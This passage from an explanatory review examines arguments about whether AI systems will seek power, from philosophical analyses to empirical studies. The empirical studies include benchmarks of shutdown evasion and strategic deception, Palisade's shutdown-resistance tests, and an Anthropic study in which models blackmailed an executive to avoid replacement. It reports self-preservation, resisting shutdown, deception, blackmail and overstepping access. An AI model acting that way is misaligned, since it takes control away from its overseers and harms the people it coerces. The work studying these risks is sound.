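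He rejects the view, which he attributes to LeCun, that models will simply do what people train them to do. Developers have already seen too much deception, cheating and other strange behaviour for that. He also rejects the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, and reconstructs the argument for it roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
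2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them.
3. The model learns this as a general lesson. It either comes to seek power for its own sake or reasons about each task in a way that leads it to seek power.
4. It applies the lesson to the real world, at humanity's expense.

Amodei doesn't dispute the second step, the usefulness claim. The third step turns that claim into a prediction about training, and he thinks people have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof of it. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade and has found that neat stories about how they will generalise are often wrong.

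He thinks the argument also assumes that a model has a single, narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models inherit a wide range of human-like motivations from pre-training, and that post-training mostly selects among them. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

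Amodei does accept a more moderate argument. Training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of them will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and a few may be both. He sees no need for a specific story about how this happens, because intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control are dangerous in combination. He gives several examples of what might go wrong:

- A model might rebel because its training text includes many stories about AIs that rebel.
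- It might take a moral idea to an extreme, and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals.
- It might conclude that it is in a video game which it can win only by defeating every other player.
- It might develop a personality that would count as paranoid, violent or unstable in a person.
- It might simply have a power-hungry character, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind.

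In the last case, the model wants power for its own sake, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't cover. The other cases explain where a destructive aim might come from without relying on convergent subgoals. But a model with any of these aims would have reasons to avoid shutdown, gather resources and hide its intentions, as Bostrom described. Amodei has dropped convergence as a reason to expect a model to turn against people, but he still needs something like it to explain why such a model would be hard to stop.

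Amodei's essay isn't clear evidence that he changed his mind, because in 2016 he and his colleagues had already written that one could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent agents. He calls misalignment a real risk that is not trivial to address, though he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. In a later essay, he wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos models and the biological risks he expected next.

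### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Whether models pursue coherent goals is partly a matter for experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails is steadily pursuing the wrong thing or just behaving inconsistently. The group, which included researchers at Anthropic, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

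error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. For example, if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the error can be measured as the average squared distance from 1.

| Correct answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
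|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The most reliable model in this invented example is also the most "incoherent", because the measure is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, not the amount of inconsistency. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure based on answer probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

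The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about behaviour relevant to AI risk. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To check, the researchers split the responses to each science question and each software task at the median length. The longer responses were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

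The effect of model size was less uniform. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and stayed the same or became more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. As a simple version of training a language model to act as an optimiser, Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

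The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers reduced it to about a thirty-second of its original level, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

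Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their results support this for the kinds of failure they measured, but they deliberately chose tasks with clear right answers. The classic argument is about badly specified objectives, and they warn that in those cases the error due to the wrong objective might come to dominate as models improve.

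The measure can also miss a rare coherent failure. Suppose a model does its job in 29 runs and in the thirtieth carries out a careful plan to escape. The plan makes that run different from the others, so it counts as variance, just as a random slip would. Amodei's moderate argument requires only that *some* failures be coherent, and high average incoherence doesn't rule that out.

To explain their results, Hägele and colleagues point out that systems which optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. This argument favours the optimists, but it has the same weakness as the counting arguments that Belrose and Pope criticised. Optimisers could be rare among possible systems and still be a common result of training, especially when companies are working hard to build agents that complete long tasks. Amodei expects long-term coherence to increase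 as models take on such tasks. He and Hägele's group could both be right if models succeed at longer tasks while their remaining failures become more erratic.

### Does it matter what today's models are like?

Many of Amodei's critics thought he had attacked an argument nobody made. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the paperclip maximiser has a single goal only to make the example easier to explain. A superintelligence that valued paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would compare its options in the same way, with more terms to add up, and would have just as much use for matter and energy.

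Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes no difference here, but adding goals that restrict how the agent may act, such as a refusal to deceive people, can change whether or how it seeks resources. Amodei had criticized the assumptions that a model has a single goal and that it chooses its actions purely as means to an end. Yudkowsky's reply addresses only the first.

Mowshowitz addressed the second. He argued that a system guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that becoming more powerful is good, unless its rules made it rather dumb. He saw psychological complexity as a way of coping with limited abilities, so he expected a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow it and act, in effect, optimally. But a system that values power within limits may stop far short of taking over. The dispute is about whether training would preserve those limits.

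In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, another critic argued that outcome-directed reasoning is powerful whatever today's models are like, citing economics, biology, computer security and competitive games as evidence. The critic claimed that an AI system without any tendency to seek power won't be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks. And if someone did build a capable system without that tendency, the critic argued, someone else could build a stronger one with it, probably with less effort.

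A defender of Amodei answered that a system can understand such reasoning without being motivated by it. A consequentialist agent asked to write some software looks for whatever makes it most likely that the software will get written, and may notice that taking over the world would help. An agent whose training has shaped it to write good code just starts writing. It might follow the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, just as a person can find an argument sound but feel no inclination to do what it recommends.

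Human skill gives some support to both sides. Putting people on the Moon required working backwards from the goal, but experts in established fields often see the right move at once, while novices try to reason everything out. The critic thought such examples missed the point, and that fierce competition with few limits on time or resources reveals more about powerful agents. The critic would hold this position even if developers could build AI that didn't work backwards from goals, or if current training didn't produce such reasoning for a while.

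By then the defender was predicting how language models will behave if developers keep building them in roughly the present way, while the critic was predicting which systems will win in the long run, when many developers compete and the strongest system matters most. The critic's view could be correct and still give little guidance about the next few generations of models. It also holds only if nobody can prevent the more dangerous systems, which depends as much on companies and governments as on the technology.

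Another participant suggested that the result depends on how long a system waits to learn whether an action worked. Pre-training gives feedback on every token, which favours imitation, while long delays favour planning. If so, language models could become more consequentialist as developers train them on projects that last for weeks.

Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) offers the most detailed case that imitation can't produce superintelligence. Byrnes believes that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways in practice. It can search for actions that will meet its objective, or it can copy skilled humans. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from copying, and that this is why they aren't ruthless. But he expects superintelligence to require search, whether developers add it to language models or invent another kind of AI.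 He argues that this search makes innocent objectives dangerous, for example by turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He asks whether they would invent new sciences and technologies as humanity did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors would build up. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would replace whatever the models had learned from people.

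One commenter objected that people also invent things by pursuing results, and their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might include both the inventiveness and the restraint. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe learns something entirely new. Experiments could prove this claim wrong. Amodei had written a month earlier that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which suggests that imitation combined with reinforcement learning can go some way beyond its human examples. It is harder to test how much of the restraint would survive reinforcement learning, because a model that has kept it may behave the same as one that is only waiting for a better opportunity to be ruthless.

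## How strong a conclusion does the argument support?

Amodei thought people had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof that AI systems will seek power. Since 2021, several philosophers have stated the argument in enough detail to assess what it proves. Most of them ask what would follow for an agent that chooses its actions by their expected outcomes, and leave aside how developers train language models.

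### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote the version of the argument that critics most often discuss. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, he estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that convergent subgoals enter the argument in the third and fourth premises.

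| Premise | Probability | Role of convergent subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents, at a price they can afford | 65% | None |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | None |
| Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | It is hard to find a useful goal that power would not serve |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | Power helps with most goals |
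| The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power | 40% | Only indirect |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The total depends a good deal on convergence. Cutting the fourth figure alone from 65% to 10% would lower the original 5% to less than 1%.

In 2025 Carlsmith restated the argument as a set of conditions that an AI system must meet before anyone need worry about it seeking power. It must have agency, meaning that it makes plans and acts on them. It must have motivation, meaning that it cares about results that power could help bring about. And it must have an incentive, meaning that seeking power looks better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative. He observed that appeals to instrumental convergence tend to pass over the incentive. They show that more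 power would be useful to an agent, but not that an attempt to get it would probably succeed, or that the agent would do worse by cooperating.

Suppose an AI values control of its company's computers at 100, doing its job at 30, and getting caught at 0 (these numbers are invented). An attempt to take control with a 20% chance of success is worth 20, so the AI does its job. With a 40% chance, the attempt is worth 40, so the AI makes it, even though its final goal is the same.

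Katja Grace questioned the agency condition in 2022. Companies have good reasons to want systems that stick to a task and work around obstacles, but this is only a modest degree of goal-directedness. The machine in the classic argument ranks every possible future and tries to bring about the highest-ranked one it can. Reasons to expect modestly goal-directed systems are not automatically reasons to expect a machine like that. The best reply is Grace's own 2021 argument that pressure towards coherence may make modestly goal-directed systems more strongly so over time. That argument gives a direction of change, but not how far or how fast a system would move.

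### More resources rather than what?

Bostrom wrote that convergent subgoals raise the chance that an agent will achieve its goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what baseline they raise it above. The baseline can't always be the agent's chance if it does nothing, because sometimes doing nothing is how the agent achieves its goal. For example, a job applicant might be certain to get the post unless he pesters the committee. Doing nothing gets him the job, but it can't raise his chance above what it would be if he did nothing.

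Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. How alarming a conclusion is then depends partly on how likely the agent is to face that choice. For example, a man called Brett has a reason to eat human flesh rather than poison, because the flesh would serve almost any goal of his better. This isn't alarming, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two.

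Sharadin thinks the case for unlimited resources faces the same difficulty. For nearly any goal, an agent does better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none. This is not very worrying, because agents will rarely face that choice, and people could give every agent a basic income to make sure of it. The more worrying claim, that nearly every goal gives an agent reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

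One reply follows Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. A sufficiently thorough gum buyer could likewise spend the million dollars making sure the shop stays open, which would slightly raise the chance of success. Some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, also have no natural end. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes *having* a fortune from *pursuing* one, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in ways that leave the agent worse off than if it had aimed lower.

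This second answer is weaker for more capable agents, because a very capable agent may find the pursuit easy and safe. Bostrom made the same assumption when he imagined a machine that needs to launch only one self-copying probe. Sharadin's first answer is also less reassuring if companies deliberately give their systems open-ended projects. His argument still refutes the claim that almost any goal, in almost any situation, gives an agent reason to acquire resources without limit.

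### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its final goals unchanged, even though this seems the hardest subgoal on Bostrom's list to dispute. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons, and point out that the convergence thesis concerns only means. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. Once it has dropped the goal, it can't fail in this way.

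In one example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she never neglected a goal while she had it.

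A critic replied that there is such a moment, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then and knows that it won't be blue unless she goes on wanting it, so keeping the goal is a necessary means, like buying the paint. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection and answered that keeping a goal is a special kind of means, because the failure to keep it comes only after the goal has gone.

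Readers put the disagreement into symbols. Let *V*₀ be the agent's present goal, *V*ₜ the goal it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise either of two sums:

present-goal agent: E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)]

current-goal agent: E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

If Marian is a present-goal agent, she judges Wednesday's wall by what she wants on Tuesday, so she presses the button. A current-goal agent doesn't have this reason to press it. As one reader noted, it might even want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, which would make it an odd machine to build.

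In the same discussion, Southan narrowed the claim, saying that preserving a goal is usually a good way to achieve it and that an agent may rationally do so. The paper argues only that an agent that abandons its goal makes no mistake about means. Southan also found it plausible that developers will build machines that judge the future by their present goals, since humans are roughly like that. So the objection shows that rationality does not require every possible agent to preserve its goals, but it offers little reassurance about a machine that already judges the future by its present goals.

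### What random goals would predict

If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we might treat them as a random draw. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow does this for an imaginary AI called Sia. He assigns a random value to each way the world might turn out, independently of the others and with no outcome favoured in advance. When Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because the difference between their expected values is a weighted sum of random numbers that is as likely to be positive as negative.

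Gallow found three biases in richer settings: Sia tends to favor options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires, and options that keep more choices open for later. The first bias is often small. Suppose two options each lead to a definite result, and a third is an even gamble between two other results. If the values of the results follow a bell curve, Sia picks the gamble about 30% of the time and each definite result about 35% of the time. Gallow found no general bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

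One reader objected that convergence is about getting into a better position for later choices, so a single choice has nothing to do with it, and that none of the models included anything like acquiring resources. Gallow replied that he wanted results that hold for every decision, and that he had extended them to sequences of choices. The objection is sound for the single choice. Sia's bias towards keeping choices open is more important, because if money or computing power opens up more choices, she is biased towards those resources too. Gallow shows that whether they do depends on her surroundings and can't be deduced from rationality alone.

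### Why power is hard to rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from the same ignorance about goals and reaches a more favourable result. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries open to it, where a lottery is the set of probabilities that an available strategy gives to the possible final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a random draw that favours no outcome over another, excludes no combination of values, and never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

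He then defines three grades of convergence. When the random agent is offered a choice between more and less of something, convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more, strict if it is more likely to choose more, and absolute if it is practically certain to. Which grade applies to power depends on how one defines "more power".

| A position gives more power if its set of lotteries | Grade of convergence |
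|---|---|
| Contains all the lotteries of the other position, and some others | Strict |
| Extends beyond those of the other position in every direction | Absolute |
| Contains all of them and some others, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Extends beyond them in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Survival fits this scheme well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, while a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for money and energy is a little more tenuous, since it assumes they help with every end. He also grants that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely contains everything that another offers.

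Relabelling makes more options comparable, but Tarsney proved that no definition can rank all options and still predict what a random agent will choose. In a version of his example, four candidates are running for an office, and an AI can acquire one of two powers. A veto lets it exclude one candidate and gives the other three equal chances of winning. An endorsement gives one candidate a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each.

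Suppose one AI values three of the four candidates at 1 and the fourth at 0, while another values one candidate at 1 and the other three at 0.

| What the AI can do | Expected value if easy to please | Expected value if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each candidate has a chance of 1/4) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Veto one candidate | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Endorse one candidate | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Appoint the winner | 1.00 | 1.00 |

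The easy-to-please AI would choose the veto and the hard-to-please one would choose the endorsement, so no ranking of the two by power predicts both choices. To predict which one a random agent will probably choose, we need to know whether agents of its kind tend to be easy or hard to please, which is already knowledge about their goals.

In the last row, the AI can appoint the winner, which gives it what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than this, whatever its goals. Because expected values change smoothly with the probabilities, *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive. Agents with quite different goals therefore agree that such power is worth having, although they disagree about smaller powers.

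Agents may also take risks to gain power. Suppose each AI starts with no influence, and a failed attempt to gain the power of appointment leaves it with an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please AI tries if the chance of success is above 25%, while the easy-to-please one tries only if it is above 75%. If the easy-to-please AI already has the veto, it has nothing to gain and never tries. Tarsney likewise makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides.

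His result makes the strength of the prediction depend on the agent's situation. Convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the position of Bostrom's singleton. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't control everything and pursuing power means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Whether one system will suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, which is disputed, therefore affects what agents would want to do as well as whether they could succeed.

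Tarsney leaves two gaps open. First, an agent may dislike seeking power in itself, although if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy it. Second, one agent can gain power without reducing another's. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and all of them are too polite to object to anyone's choice, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents who want different things and won't give way are more likely to gain power by taking it from each other.

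He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw, or that alignment will be hard. Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows therefore applies to these theorems too. They describe what we should expect when we know nothing about how an agent got its goals, but developers know something about that.

### From some power to all of it

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that correspond closely to the usefulness, pursuit and disempowerment claims. His version of the disempowerment claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents will pursue certain subgoals to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that pursuit doesn't follow from usefulness. Most people have a use for more money, but few rob banks, even when they might get away with it, because they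 have other values that outweigh the money. Catastrophic pursuit doesn't follow from ordinary pursuit either, since someone who wants a monthly salary may find world domination unappealing.

Defenders of the argument usually supply the missing step by appealing to misalignment. They say developers will deploy systems with the wrong goals, and those systems will go too far in pursuing them. Thorstad replies that misalignment is easy to establish in a weak sense but hard in a strong one. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that that goal outweighed everything else.

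Thorstad grants that training can instil faulty goals, but he doubts that the known examples scale up. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours in order to test cures for cancer quickly. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. The refusal is fair evidence that a language model understands what people mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do, because a system may recognise that something is wrong and still do it. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that defenders of the argument have to argue that AI systems would severely lack at least one of them.

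He also objects to the way Turner's theorems count states, which relies on shutdown being a single state. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an easy remedy, or a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland amount to the same thing, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

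Tarsney's first definition of power avoids this objection because it compares what an agent can do in each position without counting states. An agent that stays active and can enter Dreamland later has every option that Dreamland offers, plus others. Any reason to stay active therefore comes from those extra options, regardless of how many states Dreamland contains.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith's argument requires. It concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", while Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. One such system may be enough for a catastrophe if nothing stops it. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But a defender who relies on a few bad cases gives up most of the appeal of convergence,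 which was that it promised a conclusion about almost any agent. The defender now has to estimate how often training produces an agent with harmful enough goals, and how likely people and other machines are to contain it.

### Shutdown before a catastrophe

Some people object to Carlsmith's fifth premise on the grounds that operators would switch off an AI if it became dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether convergence defeats this objection. The usual argument is that survival is useful to an agent, so the agent would pursue survival and therefore resist shutdown. Thorstad finds two gaps in this argument. First, survival may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so one has to consider all its goals and their weights. Second, the cases that matter are those in which the agent is about to cause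 a catastrophe, which would itself thwart many of the goals an agent might have.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved a more formal result. He assumed, among other things, that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed.

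Thorstad adds a request to Thornley's model. His dog wants to eat the disgusting thing it found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that people expect something terrible, which should make the AI less confident in its plan. If it cares about people's wishes, it will also no longer be indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button.

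This point also follows from the off-switch game, and it has the same limit. A request gives an agent new information about whether its plan is good *for people*. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that people object, which it may have expected, but nothing that makes the plan worse by its own standards. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume such an agent, but asks them to justify the assumption. He adds that an agent can sometimes disobey without being deadly, as his dog does.

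He makes a similar complaint about the later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that every reward function consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either, even if albino snakes never came up. Trained networks also generalize from familiar cases to new ones, so the assumption describes them poorly. But it doesn't follow that they generalize correctly about shutdown.

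Thorstad warns that overestimating the problem has drawbacks. One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The trained agents choose at random whether to press it, and collect nearly as many coins as they can in the time they have. Suppose a short life allows one coin and a long one allows ten. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets ten, while a trained agent that presses it half the time averages 5.5. The loss grows with the value of the extra time. Whether it is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and on what happens when they do.

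### What survives

The usefulness claim holds up well against these objections, but its scope is narrower than Omohundro suggested. For an agent that chooses actions by their outcomes, staying in operation and keeping options open are useful for most goals. Extreme wealth is useful for fewer goals, and is worth pursuing only if it is easy enough to acquire.

The pursuit claim holds without much further information when one option gives an agent everything another does and more, or when the agent can easily gain near-absolute power. In other cases, it needs premises about the agent's other values, its alternatives and its chances of success. Southan, Ward and Semler's objection does not undermine the claim for agents that judge the future by their present goals.

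All of these arguments need more than convergence to support the disempowerment claim. Training must also produce at least one agent with sufficiently harmful goals, and that agent must be in circumstances where it expects to gain more by taking control than by cooperating, and can succeed. Carlsmith already allowed for much of this doubt by assigning low probabilities to some of his premises, so someone can accept nearly all of the criticism and still think the danger is serious.

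## What do tests and incidents show about convergent subgoals in AI models?

Whether AI systems pursue convergent subgoals depends on what training has given them, so philosophy alone can't settle the question. Since 2025, researchers have placed language models in invented situations where survival or extra access would be useful, and tallied what the models did. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

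### What would count as evidence

A model that keeps working after someone tells it to expect a shutdown may be doing so as a means to an end, as Bostrom's thesis would explain it, or for other reasons. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by changing the situation.

| Explanation | Why the model keeps going | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent subgoal | Staying on helps it reach its goal | Arranging for someone else to reach the goal if it shuts down |
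| Role-play | The scene resembles stories in which an AI rebels | Removing the details that suggest such a story |
| Ambiguous instructions | It takes its operators to want the task finished first | Saying plainly that shutdown comes first |
| Trained habit | Training rewarded it for getting past whatever interrupted a task | Retraining it |

What the model pursues also matters, because money or an administrator's password would help with almost any task, while picking a particular lock opens only one door. The best evidence would therefore come from models that have quite different tasks but all pursue the same few things, and stop pursuing them when they are no longer useful.

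A trained habit is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from a convergent subgoal. If training rewards a model for gaining access on many different tasks, the model may learn to seek access without working out each time why it helps. Omohundro's definition of a "drive" is broad enough to include such a habit.

### InstrumentalEval and the OLMo-3 checkpoints

He, Li and colleagues tried to measure convergent subgoals directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They expected models trained directly by reinforcement learning to show more of them than models trained on human feedback, and they described a model that was supposed to make money and set about copying itself. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories:

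- evading shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- running copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- strategically appearing aligned
- deceptive behaviour

A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

Half of these categories concern deception, which isn't among Bostrom's five subgoals, although the treacherous turn he describes depends on it. Resource acquisition, the subgoal that matters most to his argument, has no category of its own. Some of the prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and has to give its plans, including steps that "humans may not immediately notice". A model that supplies such a step may simply be answering the question.

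The benchmark is more useful for comparing stages of one model's training than for judging a model by itself. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, from successive stages of training. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check makes a model more likely to express convergent subgoals.

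| Stage of training | Answers that count, out of 76 | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

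The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. If each of those 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but it was higher than the smaller model's rate at both stages.

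Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths or code gives it little direct reason to gather resources, protect itself or deceive anyone. Drexler made much the same point about bounded tasks.

The measurements are less reliable than the curve suggests. At the peak, a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The two agreed on 88% at the end, but judges who each flagged 12% of answers at random would already agree on 79%. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a plan. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit alone could have lowered their scores. Alparslan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, though they warn against using their result to argue that such training is safe. Their study is fair evidence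 that reinforcement learning need not make a model write more alarming plans, but it did not test whether any version would carry one out.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, tested whether models would resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues had models work through a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In later tests of thirteen models, the highest resistance rate under any prompt wording was 97%.

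The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Models tended to resist shutdown more when the prompt said they would never run again. That should make no difference to a model that resists only to finish its maths problems, since shutdown leaves them unfinished either way, but it would matter to a model imitating a character who fears death.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by reading the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test. The model was trying to finish its assigned problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. It had been given two incompatible instructions and not told clearly which mattered more. When the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

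The reanalysis is evidence against the idea that these models valued survival for its own sake, which Bostrom never claimed. A model that removes an obstacle to finish its maths problems is behaving like Russell's coffee robot. But Russell's robot would keep resisting after a clear request, because its reward depends only on coffee, whereas these models stopped resisting as soon as they understood what people wanted. Staying on was useful to them, but their training to follow instructions outweighed this.

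Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading systems and may be difficult to eliminate. Thorstad replies that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well be evidence against widespread resistance. He also distinguishes the modest finding that some current systems resist in some situations from the claim that future systems would resist when they were about to cause a catastrophe. The maths test is only weak evidence about the second claim, because answering a few more problems harms nobody and the model has no strong reason to treat the shutdown as important.

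### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

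This study tests the convergence thesis more directly than the shutdown tests do, because the researchers varied the model's possible reasons for blackmail separately. When nobody planned to replace the model and the company's plans didn't conflict with its assigned goal, it almost never resorted to blackmail. In another version, the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. Several models still blackmailed the executive, although an agent that valued its survival only as a means to its goal would have had much less reason to resist replacement.

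Marks and colleagues' persona model explains that last result better than Bostrom's thesis does. An AI that has learned from human writing how characters behave when threatened with replacement may resist whoever is going to take over its work.

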